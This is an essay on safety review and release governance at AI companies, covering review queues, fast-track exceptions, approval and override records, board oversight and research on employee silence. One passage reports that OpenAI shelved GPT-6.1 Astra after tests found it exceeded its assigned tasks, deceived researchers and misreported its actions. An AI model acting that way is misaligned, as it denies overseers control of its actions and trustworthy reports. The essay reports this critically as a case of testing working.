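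The company also has to decide which version of the model starts the review period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists three options: the first version, the final one, or any version similar enough to the one that people will use. Counting from the first version lets a team change the model during the review without losing any time. Counting from the final version means that a trivial correction can delay the launch by weeks. The third option is probably best, provided that the safety team decides what counts as similar enough.

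annawang would impose the wait before a company's own staff can use a model, starting at ten calendar days and perhaps rising to 90. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research similarly argues that tests of a final version shortly before release could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

Most releases need far less than six weeks' notice. For the great majority of the 200 weekly changes at the invented company, two working days would give someone time to read the notice and ask for a review if necessary. The register can store a minimum notice period for each type of release and reject any release date that doesn't allow for it.

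### Why reviews take so long when the team is busy

The schedule for the memory feature works only if a reviewer is free on 2 March, which is a big assumption at the current pace of releases. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis (2026) described its release schedule as still accelerating. Shao (2026) reported that earlier in the year Google shipped four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days while repeatedly delaying its flagship. If each of the four autumn models had needed a 29-day review, the reviewers would usually have had two or three under way at once.

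Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how delays grow as a team nears its capacity. If a safety team can complete an average of 10 reviews a month, then in the simplest model the average time from request to result is 1/(10 − arrivals) months, where "arrivals" is the average number of requests a month and must be below 10.

| Requests a month | Average time to a result | Time within which 90% of results arrive |
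|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 8 | 0.5 months | 1.2 months |
| 9 | 1 month | 2.3 months |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 4.6 months |

Each review takes about three days of work on average, so at 9.5 requests nearly all of the two months is waiting. Going from 8 requests to 9.5 adds 19% to the work and quadruples the total time. Requests that arrive at random sometimes come in bunches, and a team that is almost always busy has little spare time to catch up.

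The model assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. The team handles them one at a time, in order, and nobody withdraws a request. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so most reviews are short but a few are very long. The results are long-run averages. Real teams don't meet these assumptions. Companies tend to bunch launches before conferences and holidays, which makes the waits longer. If every review took the same time, the waiting would halve, and the average at 9.5 requests would fall to just over a month. The figures therefore don't predict how long a real team would take, but the steep rise near full capacity is quite general.

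The company could add reviewers. If capacity rose from 10 reviews a month to 12, the average turnaround at 9.5 requests a month would fall from two months to 0.4 months, or about 12 days. But training new reviewers would at first take time from people who are already overloaded. The safety team could instead give fewer releases a full review. Moving 1.5 requests a month to a short check would bring full reviews back to 8 a month and the average turnaround to half a month, or longer once the time spent on short checks is included.

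Longer notice lets product teams plan around the queue but doesn't shorten it. To cover 90% of cases at 9.5 requests, they would have to give notice more than four months ahead, and few of them know what they will be shipping that far in advance. A minimum lead time is therefore realistic only if the safety team keeps some of its time free, perhaps a fifth, which an executive looking for savings could easily mistake for waste.

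A company can also move a model's release date or release it to fewer people. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its cyber capability, then in September gave it to a limited set of organizations before giving it to ChatGPT's paying users.

### Fast-track reviews

Some releases can't wait three weeks. If attackers are exploiting a gap in a safeguard, users are at risk until the company ships the fix. Product teams will also ask for a quick review because a competitor has just launched something similar, which is a much weaker reason.

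annawang suggests a narrow exception for emergencies. An outside auditor could let a developer use one named version early, only to respond to a specific incident, and a standards body or legislature would soon confirm or revoke the permission. A company could copy this internally, with a second senior person checking each exception within a week. The person who grants the exception should have no launch date to meet, such as the head of safety or a deputy on call.

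As with small trials, the tests for irreversible harms must still come before the release, and the company must be able to withdraw it quickly. Someone needs to watch it from the first hour. The remaining tests can follow, with a deadline in the register. If the deadline passes before they are finished, the software should stop admitting new users.

Tests lose some of their value when they are postponed until after release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* makes this point about Claude Mythos 5.1, which the UK AI Security Institute did not get before release. A later review can still find problems, but by then the developer can no longer change the safeguards before anyone relies on them.

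Exceptions can become normal without anyone deciding that they should. The simplest check is to count them. If the safety team fast-tracks two of its ten reviews in one month and six of ten a few months later, the minimum lead time no longer applies to most releases. Either it was too long for those releases or the team has too few people, and the postponed tests help to show which. If those tests keep finding no problems, the team can shorten the standard review for that type of release. If they keep finding problems, or nobody ever completes them, the team should stop granting the exception.

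OpenAI's testers resolved in 2024 not to repeat the GPT-4o schedule, and nine months later METR had access to GPT-4.5 for only seven days. METR is an outside tester, and OpenAI's own staff may have had much longer, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Outsiders can't count a company's exceptions without access to its release register.

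## Recording who reviewed and approved a release

Most people in a company hear second-hand that the safety team has reviewed a release. A colleague mentions it in a meeting or a chat message, but may be mistaken or thinking of a different version. An approval record is a written entry by the person who made the decision, which anyone involved in the launch can check.

Suppose that on 18 March a safety specialist approves the chatbot's memory feature for 2% of paying users, on condition that it ignores anything they say about their health. The product manager tells a vice president that safety has approved memory. The vice president mentions this to the head of sales, who offers the feature to a chain of clinics. In April an engineer is asked to turn memory on for the clinics, with health information included because the customer needs it. The engineer has heard from several people that the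 feature passed review, and goes ahead.

Nobody in this story lied. The specialist approved only one version of the memory feature, for a small group and with a restriction that people left out as they repeated the news. The safety team knew about the feature and would have objected to the clinics' version, but nobody asked because everyone thought the team had already agreed.

People can also wrongly believe that a release needs no review. This mistake is harder to catch because there is no reviewer who might point out that they never approved it.

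### The Deployment Safety Board

The allegations about OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board involve both kinds of mistake. Much of what is public comes from a 2025 book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that an excerpt from the book drew on dozens of interviews with insiders.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the same excerpt, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022, before GPT-4's release, that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

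Altman may have known that two approvals were missing, or he may have heard that the joint board was happy with the whole package, or expected the other two approvals to follow. In any of these cases, the directors were relying on one person's summary of another body's decisions, and nothing in the summary gave them reason to doubt it. If they had been able to look up the approvals for the three enhancements, they would have found only one.

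Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee who testified for Musk's side in his lawsuit, thought the tested model posed no great risk. She may well be right, but the joint board existed to make that judgment before a test began. If Hagey's account is correct, Microsoft could give users the model without anyone checking that the board had approved it. When two companies share a review body, each needs a release gate that requires the body's approval.

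The other dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, who was then chief technology officer, testified about it in a video deposition that the court heard on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

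In Hagey's earlier account, Altman made the claim in a Slack message. Murati checked with the lawyer, Jason Kwon, who denied saying any such thing, and she later gave the directors a screenshot. Windows Central names the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

This is the best supported of the allegations, because Murati testified under oath and had taken part in the exchange. She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, but her testimony was not entirely hostile. She said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they dismissed him, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. She could testify directly to what each man told her, but it was harder for her to know what Altman believed when he wrote the message. He may have misunderstood a lawyer's comment about which models needed a review.

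### What the trial settled

When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman in court whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) also quotes him describing himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Both answers were general, and neither addressed the three enhancements or the message to Murati. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company. That is a good reason to be wary of his lawyers' account of the events, but it doesn't contradict Murati.

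The jury did not decide the question because it found unanimously on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims (Fortune, 2026). The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

It is also unclear whether anyone reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before its release. Molo contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. But he was asking an expert witness to assume these facts, and a lawyer's assumptions are not evidence. Murati's reported account is about what Altman told her. She checked his claim and found it was wrong, so she may still have made sure that the model went to the joint board.

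The expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour. Piedmont Exedra reported that he said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His point is sound even though he was paid to testify, because a model that nobody reviewed can still turn out to be harmless, and the person who skipped the review will then be more inclined to skip the next one.

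Altman's colleagues had no agreed record to consult, so they collected their own evidence. By Hagey's account, Murati and Sutskever sent the directors large PDF files in self-deleting Gmail messages. The New Yorker later described memos compiled by Sutskever and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Such files are a poor substitute for an approval record because the people who compile them choose what to include, usually after losing confidence in someone, and the person described has no chance to correct them.

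### What the record contains

The approval record can sit in the release register, attached to the entry for the release. This invented example is for the memory feature:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Release | Register entry 2417, chatbot memory |
| Exact version | Model build 88, system prompt 14, content filter 6 |
| Features covered | Recall of earlier conversations; uploaded files not included |
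| Users covered | Up to 2% of paying users |
| Reviewer | The specialist who ran the tests, by name |
| Evidence seen | 400 test conversations on build 88, 16–17 March, with no health information recalled; English only |
| Decision | Approved with conditions by the deputy head of safety, by name, 18 March, 4:10 p.m. |
| Conditions | Health filter stays on; users can delete what the chatbot remembers; the product manager checks complaints daily |
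| Expiry | 30 April, or earlier if the version, features or users change |
| Override | None |

An engineer who opened this entry in April would have seen that it did not cover the clinics.

The version has to be exact because product teams often keep a feature's name while changing the system behind it. Software can compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from the contents of a set of files. Changing even one character in a file almost certainly changes the code. The release gate can then check fingerprints instead of version numbers. The fingerprint must cover the system prompt, the filters and the list of tools as well as the model's own files. Otherwise someone could switch off the health filter and still get a match.

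Under strict matching, even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would void the approval. The reviewer can avoid this by listing changes that are allowed without a new decision, such as corrections to the help text.

The evidence deserves more than the word "passed". In the example, the specialist ran 400 test conversations and found no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing none in 400 independent tests would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%, so the tests can rule out rates above that with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Suppose the 2% of users in the trial have 20,000 conversations a day. A failure rate of 0.75% would mean 150 failures a day. If everyone had the feature and held a million conversations a day, it would mean 7,500. The same test result might justify the trial and be far too weak for the full launch,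 and a manager can see this only if the record gives the number of tests. (The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which is doubtful for users who don't write in English.)

Each condition needs a person responsible for it and a way to check whether it was met. "The team will monitor the feature" is of little use, because nobody can tell afterwards whether the team did. Where possible, the software should enforce the condition, as it can with the limit of 2% of users.

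An approval also needs an expiry date, even if the release doesn't change. People find new ways to misuse a model, and a harmless feature may become harmful once customers connect it to other software. When the approval expires, the company can withdraw the feature or leave it on and alert the safety team. Withdrawal is appropriate for a trial, but an alert with a deadline is usually better for a feature that millions of people rely on, because withdrawing it suddenly could also do harm.

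The person who makes the decision has to enter it using their own login. If the product manager fills in "approved by safety", the record is no more reliable than the chat messages it was meant to replace. Nobody should be able to edit an entry after it is signed. Someone who finds a mistake can add a correction, and readers can see both the correction and the original entry. In the dispute over Jen Gennai's changes to the Bard assessment, such a record would have let readers compare the two versions, which might have vindicated her.

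### Recording that a release needs no review

When a company decides that a release needs no review, it should record who made that decision and why. Otherwise a blank field can mean that the release is exempt, that a reviewer is still working on it, or that nobody asked whether it needed review.

The entry for GPT-4 Turbo would have had to name Kwon, the rule he was applying and the version he meant to exempt. Only Kwon, or someone he had appointed, could have made it. If he had never granted an exemption, Murati would have found no entry and the release would have stayed blocked. She would not have had to decide whether to believe the chief executive, or to spend time checking his claim without telling him, which few employees would do as readily as a chief technology officer.

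A lawyer is the wrong person to grant some exemptions from review. The legal team can judge whether a contract with Microsoft requires a review, but not whether the model is safe enough to release without one. A manager who hears that "legal has cleared it" may not notice the difference, so the record should state which question each person answered.

### Overrides

An override is a decision to release something even though a reviewer has refused approval or a condition hasn't been met. Executives sometimes have good reasons to override. The safety team may be considering only a small risk to users, while the chief executive also has to consider a hospital that will lose a useful service if the release is late. Executives answer for the whole company, and few would accept a system in which they could never overrule a specialist.

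An override entry should name the person who made it and give the time, the reason in that person's own words, and the refusal or condition overridden. It should also state any extra safeguards and an end date. The reviewer's recommendation should stay unchanged. For the memory feature, the entry might read: "I am releasing this to the clinics on 6 April against the safety team's advice. They lose their current system that day. Clinic staff will check every recalled detail, and the approval ends on 1 May." A colleague can then disagree with the reasoning, or find out in May whether clinic staff did check every recalled detail.

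The software should notify the safety team as soon as an executive enters an override. If the risk is serious, it should also immediately notify a director who does not work for the company, because a director who learns of the override the next quarter can comment on the decision but not change it.

Overrides are worth counting, though the count is easy to misread. Six overrides in 30 reviews may mean that executives ignore the safety team, or that the team refuses too often. No overrides in 30 reviews may mean that everyone agrees, or that executives pressure reviewers into approving releases, so no override is necessary. The record can't rule out such pressure, but it can hint at it. If a reviewer refuses a release and approves it two days later with no change to the evidence field, somebody should ask why the decision changed.

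### The case against writing it all down

Company lawyers have a reasonable objection to keeping these records. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand relevant documents, and an entry showing that an executive overrode a safety warning would be valuable evidence for anyone suing over the harm that followed. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to keep entries short or to discuss doubts by phone.

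Some General Motors employees told Anton Valukas's investigators that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to. The ignition switch had passed through many committees, and Valukas found it practically impossible to identify who had made the decisions. GM was sued anyway, and had fewer documents to show that anyone had acted sensibly.

OpenAI's experience was similar on a smaller scale. The lack of a clear record did not keep the matter out of court, because lawyers in the Musk trial had Slack messages and depositions to argue about. A clear record would have exposed someone if the allegations are true, or been Altman's best defence if they are false or exaggerated.

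Another objection is that reviewers will become timid if their names are attached to approvals. A specialist who fears blame can refuse everything, or add so many conditions that nobody reads them. The company can reduce this fear by judging reviewers on whether their conclusions were reasonable given the evidence listed, rather than on how the release turned out. A promise to do this is hard to keep after a disaster, and some reviewers won't believe it.

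The work is modest if the company keeps full records only for full reviews. At 10 full reviews a month and an hour for each record, the safety team would spend 10 hours a month on records. The several hundred other changes each need only a register entry and a note that no approval was necessary, which the software can add.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A record of who approved a release is useful only if the company has settled who has the authority to approve it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is fairly clear about this for the severe harms it covers. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

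At OpenAI, safety staff advise on releases and an executive approves them. The framework allows the executive to reject the staff's advice, so it is especially important to record the advice separately from the decision, because "OpenAI's safety process approved the model" would be true whatever the staff had advised.

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that all three bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Oversight can mean anything from receiving a quarterly report to stopping a launch, and the three bodies have different powers. A company that records decisions should list whether each body is notified, gives advice or has to approve.

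Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether to deploy a model. If they decided to deploy it after assessing its dangerous capabilities, they had to share the decision and the underlying report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects members of the company's board. The policy did not require either body's consent. Anthropic has since rewritten much of the policy, so the procedure may have changed.

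Google DeepMind relies on internal committees, such as the Responsibility and Safety Council that decided on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework also names other internal councils that may review the response when a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell from this who would prevail if a council rejected a release that a senior Google executive wanted. It is also harder to trace a committee's decision to a person, so the record should name the chair and show how each member voted.

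### What directors and trustees can find out

Natasha McCauley, a director who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. A board in that position lacks the facts it needs to judge whether to use its authority to dismiss the chief executive.

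OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet are incorporated in Delaware, where directors already have a legal right to inspect company records for purposes related to their role. But this right only helps if directors know what to ask for and the company has kept a record of it. If Altman told the board that three enhancements had been approved and no approval record existed, a director could have inspected the company's files without learning whether he was right.

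OpenAI accepted further obligations in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control of a new for-profit company. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also lets the committee's chair, who cannot be a director of the for-profit company, observe that company's board meetings and receive the information its directors get.

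That is a considerable improvement on 2022, because the committee can stop a release and its chair no longer depends entirely on what the chief executive decides to mention. But the chair sees mainly what the company's directors see, and OpenAI's directors were not told in 2022.

Critics also doubt that the foundation is independent enough to use its powers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page published a year after the agreement and openly hostile to OpenAI, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The memorandum required the foundation to add a director who was not on the company's board, and the foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The overlap helps keep the foundation informed, because the shared directors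 hear what both boards hear, but it does not make the foundation more independent when it has to tell the company to hold back a profitable release.

When Anthropic set up its trust, it agreed to give the trustees advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Selling the company would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether releasing a more capable model would. Any dispute about that would be over how to classify the release, much like the product manager's choice between "new model" and "experiment".

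The simplest remedy at all three companies would be to let a few directors or trustees read the approval records themselves. They could receive every override, every exemption for a frontier model and every approval that has expired while the release is still live, since 200 register entries a week would be too many. A director could also occasionally pick an ordinary approval and phone the reviewer named in it. An executive summarizing the records for the board would then know that someone might check the summary against the originals.

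### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

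Kanchwala (2026) reports in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope, and the other tested how it reported what it had done. The two failings are worse together, because if an agent exceeds its instructions but reports this honestly, its user can at least undo the damage.

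The decision is good evidence that safety tests at OpenAI can stop a flagship model within weeks of its launch. The company had expected this one to power both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The decision was probably easier than some because OpenAI already had new models to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. A company whose only new model failed the same tests, in the week a competitor launched, would find it harder to stop the release.

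It is not clear who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, but she may have made it, recommended it or just been the best person to describe the tests. If OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have advised, and Altman or someone he designated would have decided. But the framework is about severe harm, and a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work may not cause harm that severe. In that case, OpenAI may have used a different procedure, perhaps the one it promised after the GPT-4o update, under which problems with deception can block a launch.

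Refusals need a record as much as approvals do. The product team will want to train the model further and try again, and the next reviewer has to know which version failed, on which tests and by how much. The record should also include the standard the model had to meet, as a number or a description fixed before the results came in, because a team that nearly passed will be tempted to argue that the standard was lower. It should state which uses the refusal covers. OpenAI decided not to give GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, which leaves open whether its own staff could keep using it.

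## Why people who know of a release do not tell the safety team

A release register lists only the releases that a person or tool has entered. When one is missing, several people could usually tell the safety team about it in a one-line message. By the time a chatbot's memory feature is ready, for example, a designer has drawn its settings page, an engineer has tested it, a support manager has drafted answers to complaints, and a salesperson has described it to a customer.

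Even when many people know of a release, the safety team may not hear about it, because colleagues influence each other. If eight people know and each independently has a 20% chance of telling the safety team, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. But if all eight assume that the product manager has already told the team, or have all heard that the team delays everything, they will tend to speak or keep quiet together. In the extreme case, where they all act alike, the chance falls to 20%. Researchers call the widespread withholding of concerns or information by employees "organizational silence".

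### Fear, futility and not knowing

Employees who know of a release may not tell the safety team because they fear the consequences, think speaking up is useless, or don't realize that anyone else needs the information. The remedy depends on the cause, since a promise not to punish anyone won't lead a designer to report a release if they have never heard of the safety team.

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. They worked in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with a superior. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up in their current organization.

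Most people gave more than one reason for their silence. Thirty percent feared being labelled a troublemaker or something similar, 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, and 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion. A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, and a fifth did not want to embarrass somebody else or get them into trouble. People worried somewhat more about their standing with colleagues than about punishment. A product manager who relies on favours from other teams also has good reason to worry about their standing with colleagues.

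The sample was small (40 people) and fairly young. The students also knew what the study was about before they volunteered, so it may have attracted people who had an experience to report. On the other hand, Milliken and colleagues suspected that business students like to see themselves as outspoken and would play down their silence.

The interviews can't show how often people fail to realize that someone else needs what they know. The researchers asked about concerns that people had felt unable to raise, and a designer who doesn't realize that the safety team would care about a settings page has no such concern to describe. Much of the research on silence has the same gap, because it studies people who knew they had something to say.

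### How a whole company falls silent

Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, summarize a model they published in 2000 to explain why most of a company's employees might keep quiet about the same problems. It works roughly like this:

1. Senior managers dislike criticism, particularly from subordinates. They tend to regard criticism from below as less accurate than criticism from above, and as more of a threat to their authority.
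2. They also hold beliefs that they seldom state: employees mainly look after themselves, management knows best, and agreement is a sign of a healthy company.
3. These fears and beliefs affect how they run the company. They make decisions centrally, set up few channels for feedback and rarely survey their staff. They show irritation with people who bring bad news, and ask for the opinions of those likely to agree with them.
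4. Employees compare notes on what this behaviour means. Suppose someone criticizes a plan and later misses a promotion. The two events may be unconnected, but once the story has gone round the office, many people will believe that the company punishes critics.
5. Staff come to share a sense that speaking up is dangerous or useless. Managers take the resulting quiet for agreement. Employees who feel shut out may also become less committed, which seems to confirm the managers' low opinion of them.

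Morrison and Milliken expect more silence where top managers have worked together for a long time, where the hierarchy has many levels, and where managers differ from their staff in characteristics such as age, gender or ethnicity. They also expect employees who work closely together to settle on a shared view sooner, because those employees talk more.

At an AI company, people might tell a story about a product manager who told the safety team about a minor update, waited three weeks for a review and lost a customer. Even if this happened only once, four years ago, new product managers would still hear about it in their first month.

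Morrison and Milliken assembled the model from earlier research and did not test it as a whole. Parts of it are hard to test because managers can't easily report beliefs they have never put into words. Morrison and Milliken cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. This result fits the model, but it also fits many other explanations.

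### Frank teams and unspoken rules

Teams in the same company can differ a great deal in psychological safety, the shared belief that members can take personal risks, such as admitting a mistake, without the others embarrassing or rejecting them. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, measured it by surveying 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. Respondents rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team."

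Teams with more psychological safety also did more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, which includes asking for help, discussing errors and getting information from other parts of the company. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the same people gave both ratings, and someone who likes their team may rate everything about it highly. When managers outside the teams rated the learning behaviour, the correlation was still 0.60. We can't tell from the survey which came first, because discussing errors may also make a team feel safer.

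An AI company can be fairly open overall and still have a product team whose members keep bad news to themselves. Team members can also be very frank with each other but tell outsiders nothing.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for rules about speaking up that employees take for granted. They conducted interviews at a large corporation, then used a survey to find out whether people elsewhere held similar beliefs. In two further studies, they developed questionnaires to measure belief in five of the rules. The results helped predict silence beyond what other known influences could explain. A blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five. Employees assume that the boss identifies with whatever they want to criticize. They think they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they shouldn't bypass the boss, and that they shouldn't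 embarrass the boss. They also expect speaking up to hurt their careers.

The rule about data is especially awkward for a safety team because collecting the data is the team's job, so a product manager with a vague worry about a feature has none. The rule against bypassing the boss can also stop an employee from notifying the team if the boss has already called the launch too small to report.

People who follow these rules may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". Someone who feels this way may honestly deny being afraid, so a staff survey that asks only about fear would miss them.

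Most of this research is about people talking to their own bosses, but the safety team is usually in another department. Detert et al. pointed out in 2013 that existing theory did not specify how speaking to one's boss differs from speaking to colleagues or to leaders elsewhere in the organization. Writing to the safety team may be easier than criticizing a manager in person, but it may be harder if the rest of the product team sees it as informing on them.

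Senior people outside the product team can also affect whether employees speak up. Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* summarizes a 2010 study in which James Detert and Linda Treviño drew on 89 interviews at a large high-tech company. When employees explained their beliefs about speaking up, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss. A vice president who jokingly calls the safety team the "launch prevention department" could thus discourage even employees they have never met from telling the team about a release.

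### Nokia's optimistic reports

At the end of 2007, Nokia made half of all smartphones sold in the world. By the autumn of 2010, it had still not produced one to match Apple's iPhone. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) investigates why, using 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers, and with outside experts.

The top managers knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and it frightened them. They pressed the middle managers to deliver touch-screen phones quickly but did not fully explain how serious the threat was. The middle managers worried much less about Apple than about their superiors, some of whom had a reputation for shouting and pounding the table, so they promised dates they did not believe they could meet.

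One manager remembered a supervisor's instruction to move the data points on a chart to make the results look better. Another said that his unit kept quiet about a delay because it expected a different unit to announce one first, which would give his unit an extra six weeks without blame. A top manager recalled that products came out one or two years late, though people always said they were a month or two from completion. The executives knew too little about software to recognize that these estimates were wrong, and they put off improvements that would have taken six months because they thought the phones were almost ready.

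Nokia's executives knew that the phones were in development, but fear changed what they heard about them. A frightened product manager at an AI company might likewise put a release on the register on time but describe it as "minor improvements", or leave out a test that went badly. Two product teams that know their features work badly together may also each wait for the other to tell the safety team.

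Vuori and Huy showed the main elements of their account to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 managers from the period. Only 37 (11%) replied, and 34 of those confirmed the main findings, but many who didn't reply may have disagreed. The interviews also took place between late 2012 and early 2014, when everyone knew how badly things had gone. Managers who had failed to warn anyone might have found it more comfortable to remember that they were scared, even if they had actually misjudged the situation.

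*The curse of agility*, a history of Nokia's decline, focuses instead on the company's choices about technology and organizational design, and counts Vuori and Huy's explanation among the "simple answers". Vuori and Huy argue that structure alone can't account for what happened, because the software managers had direct formal and informal contact with top managers but didn't use it to speak up.

### Structural secrecy

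The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying NASA's 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger as a case of misconduct, in which managers had apparently broken rules to keep to a schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls discovering in the thirteenth month of the project that actions she and the official commission had taken for rule violations fully complied with NASA's rules. She eventually concluded that the cause was mistake rather than misconduct. She could draw on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews.

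Part of Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger launch is what she called "structural secrecy". Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes this as the way the division of labour, segmented information and barriers between groups prevented anyone from putting all the information together. This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything or afraid to speak up.

Summaries can leave out details that the safety team needs. Suppose the engineers' design note for the memory feature is 12 pages long, and a sentence on page 9 mentions that the chatbot will store what users say about their health. The product manager cuts the note to half a page for the head of product and keeps whatever might affect the schedule. The sentence about health is left out because storing that information is technically easy. The head of product then sends the executives a list of 40 projects with one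 line for each, including "Memory: on track for 19 March." Someone copies the list to the safety team, but it doesn't mention that the chatbot will store health information.

Everyone in this chain did their job competently. They had to leave things out, and each kept what the next reader usually asks about. The safety team received a notice of sorts, but nothing in the line about memory would make a specialist look closer.

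Meetings don't necessarily solve the problem. Edmondson cites research that found group discussions consist mainly of information members already share. People from five departments may therefore spend an hour discussing the launch date, which they all know, and never get to the one fact that only the engineer knows.

Psych Safety lists structural secrecy as one of three mechanisms in Vaughan's account, along with routine pressure to meet schedules and the gradual acceptance of danger signs as normal. Structural secrecy is also compatible with Morrison and Milliken's model. Managers who dislike bad news may set up few channels for it, and those channels may still be missing years after the managers leave. The safety team may then remain uninformed even though nobody is afraid to speak up.

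### A small launch that nobody mentioned

Suppose a product manager lets 1% of users hear the chatbot's answers in a voice of their choice. The safety team finds out a month later. When a specialist asks why nobody told the team, the manager says the launch seemed too small to mention. This may be true, if the manager didn't know that the team worries about imitations of real people's voices. But a manager who did know, and expected the team to object, would say the same thing.

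Other evidence can help to distinguish the explanations:

| Evidence | If the cause is fear | If the cause is futility | If the cause is not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages before the launch | Colleagues discuss how to avoid a review | Colleagues complain that the safety team never replies | Nobody mentions the safety team |
| Unreported releases | Mostly ones likely to meet objections | Mostly from teams whose earlier notices had no effect | Harmless and risky ones alike |
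| Answer to a direct question before the launch | Vague or late | Complete but unenthusiastic | Prompt and complete |
| What increases reporting | Protection from blame | Replies that show notices have an effect | Clear instructions on what to report and to whom |

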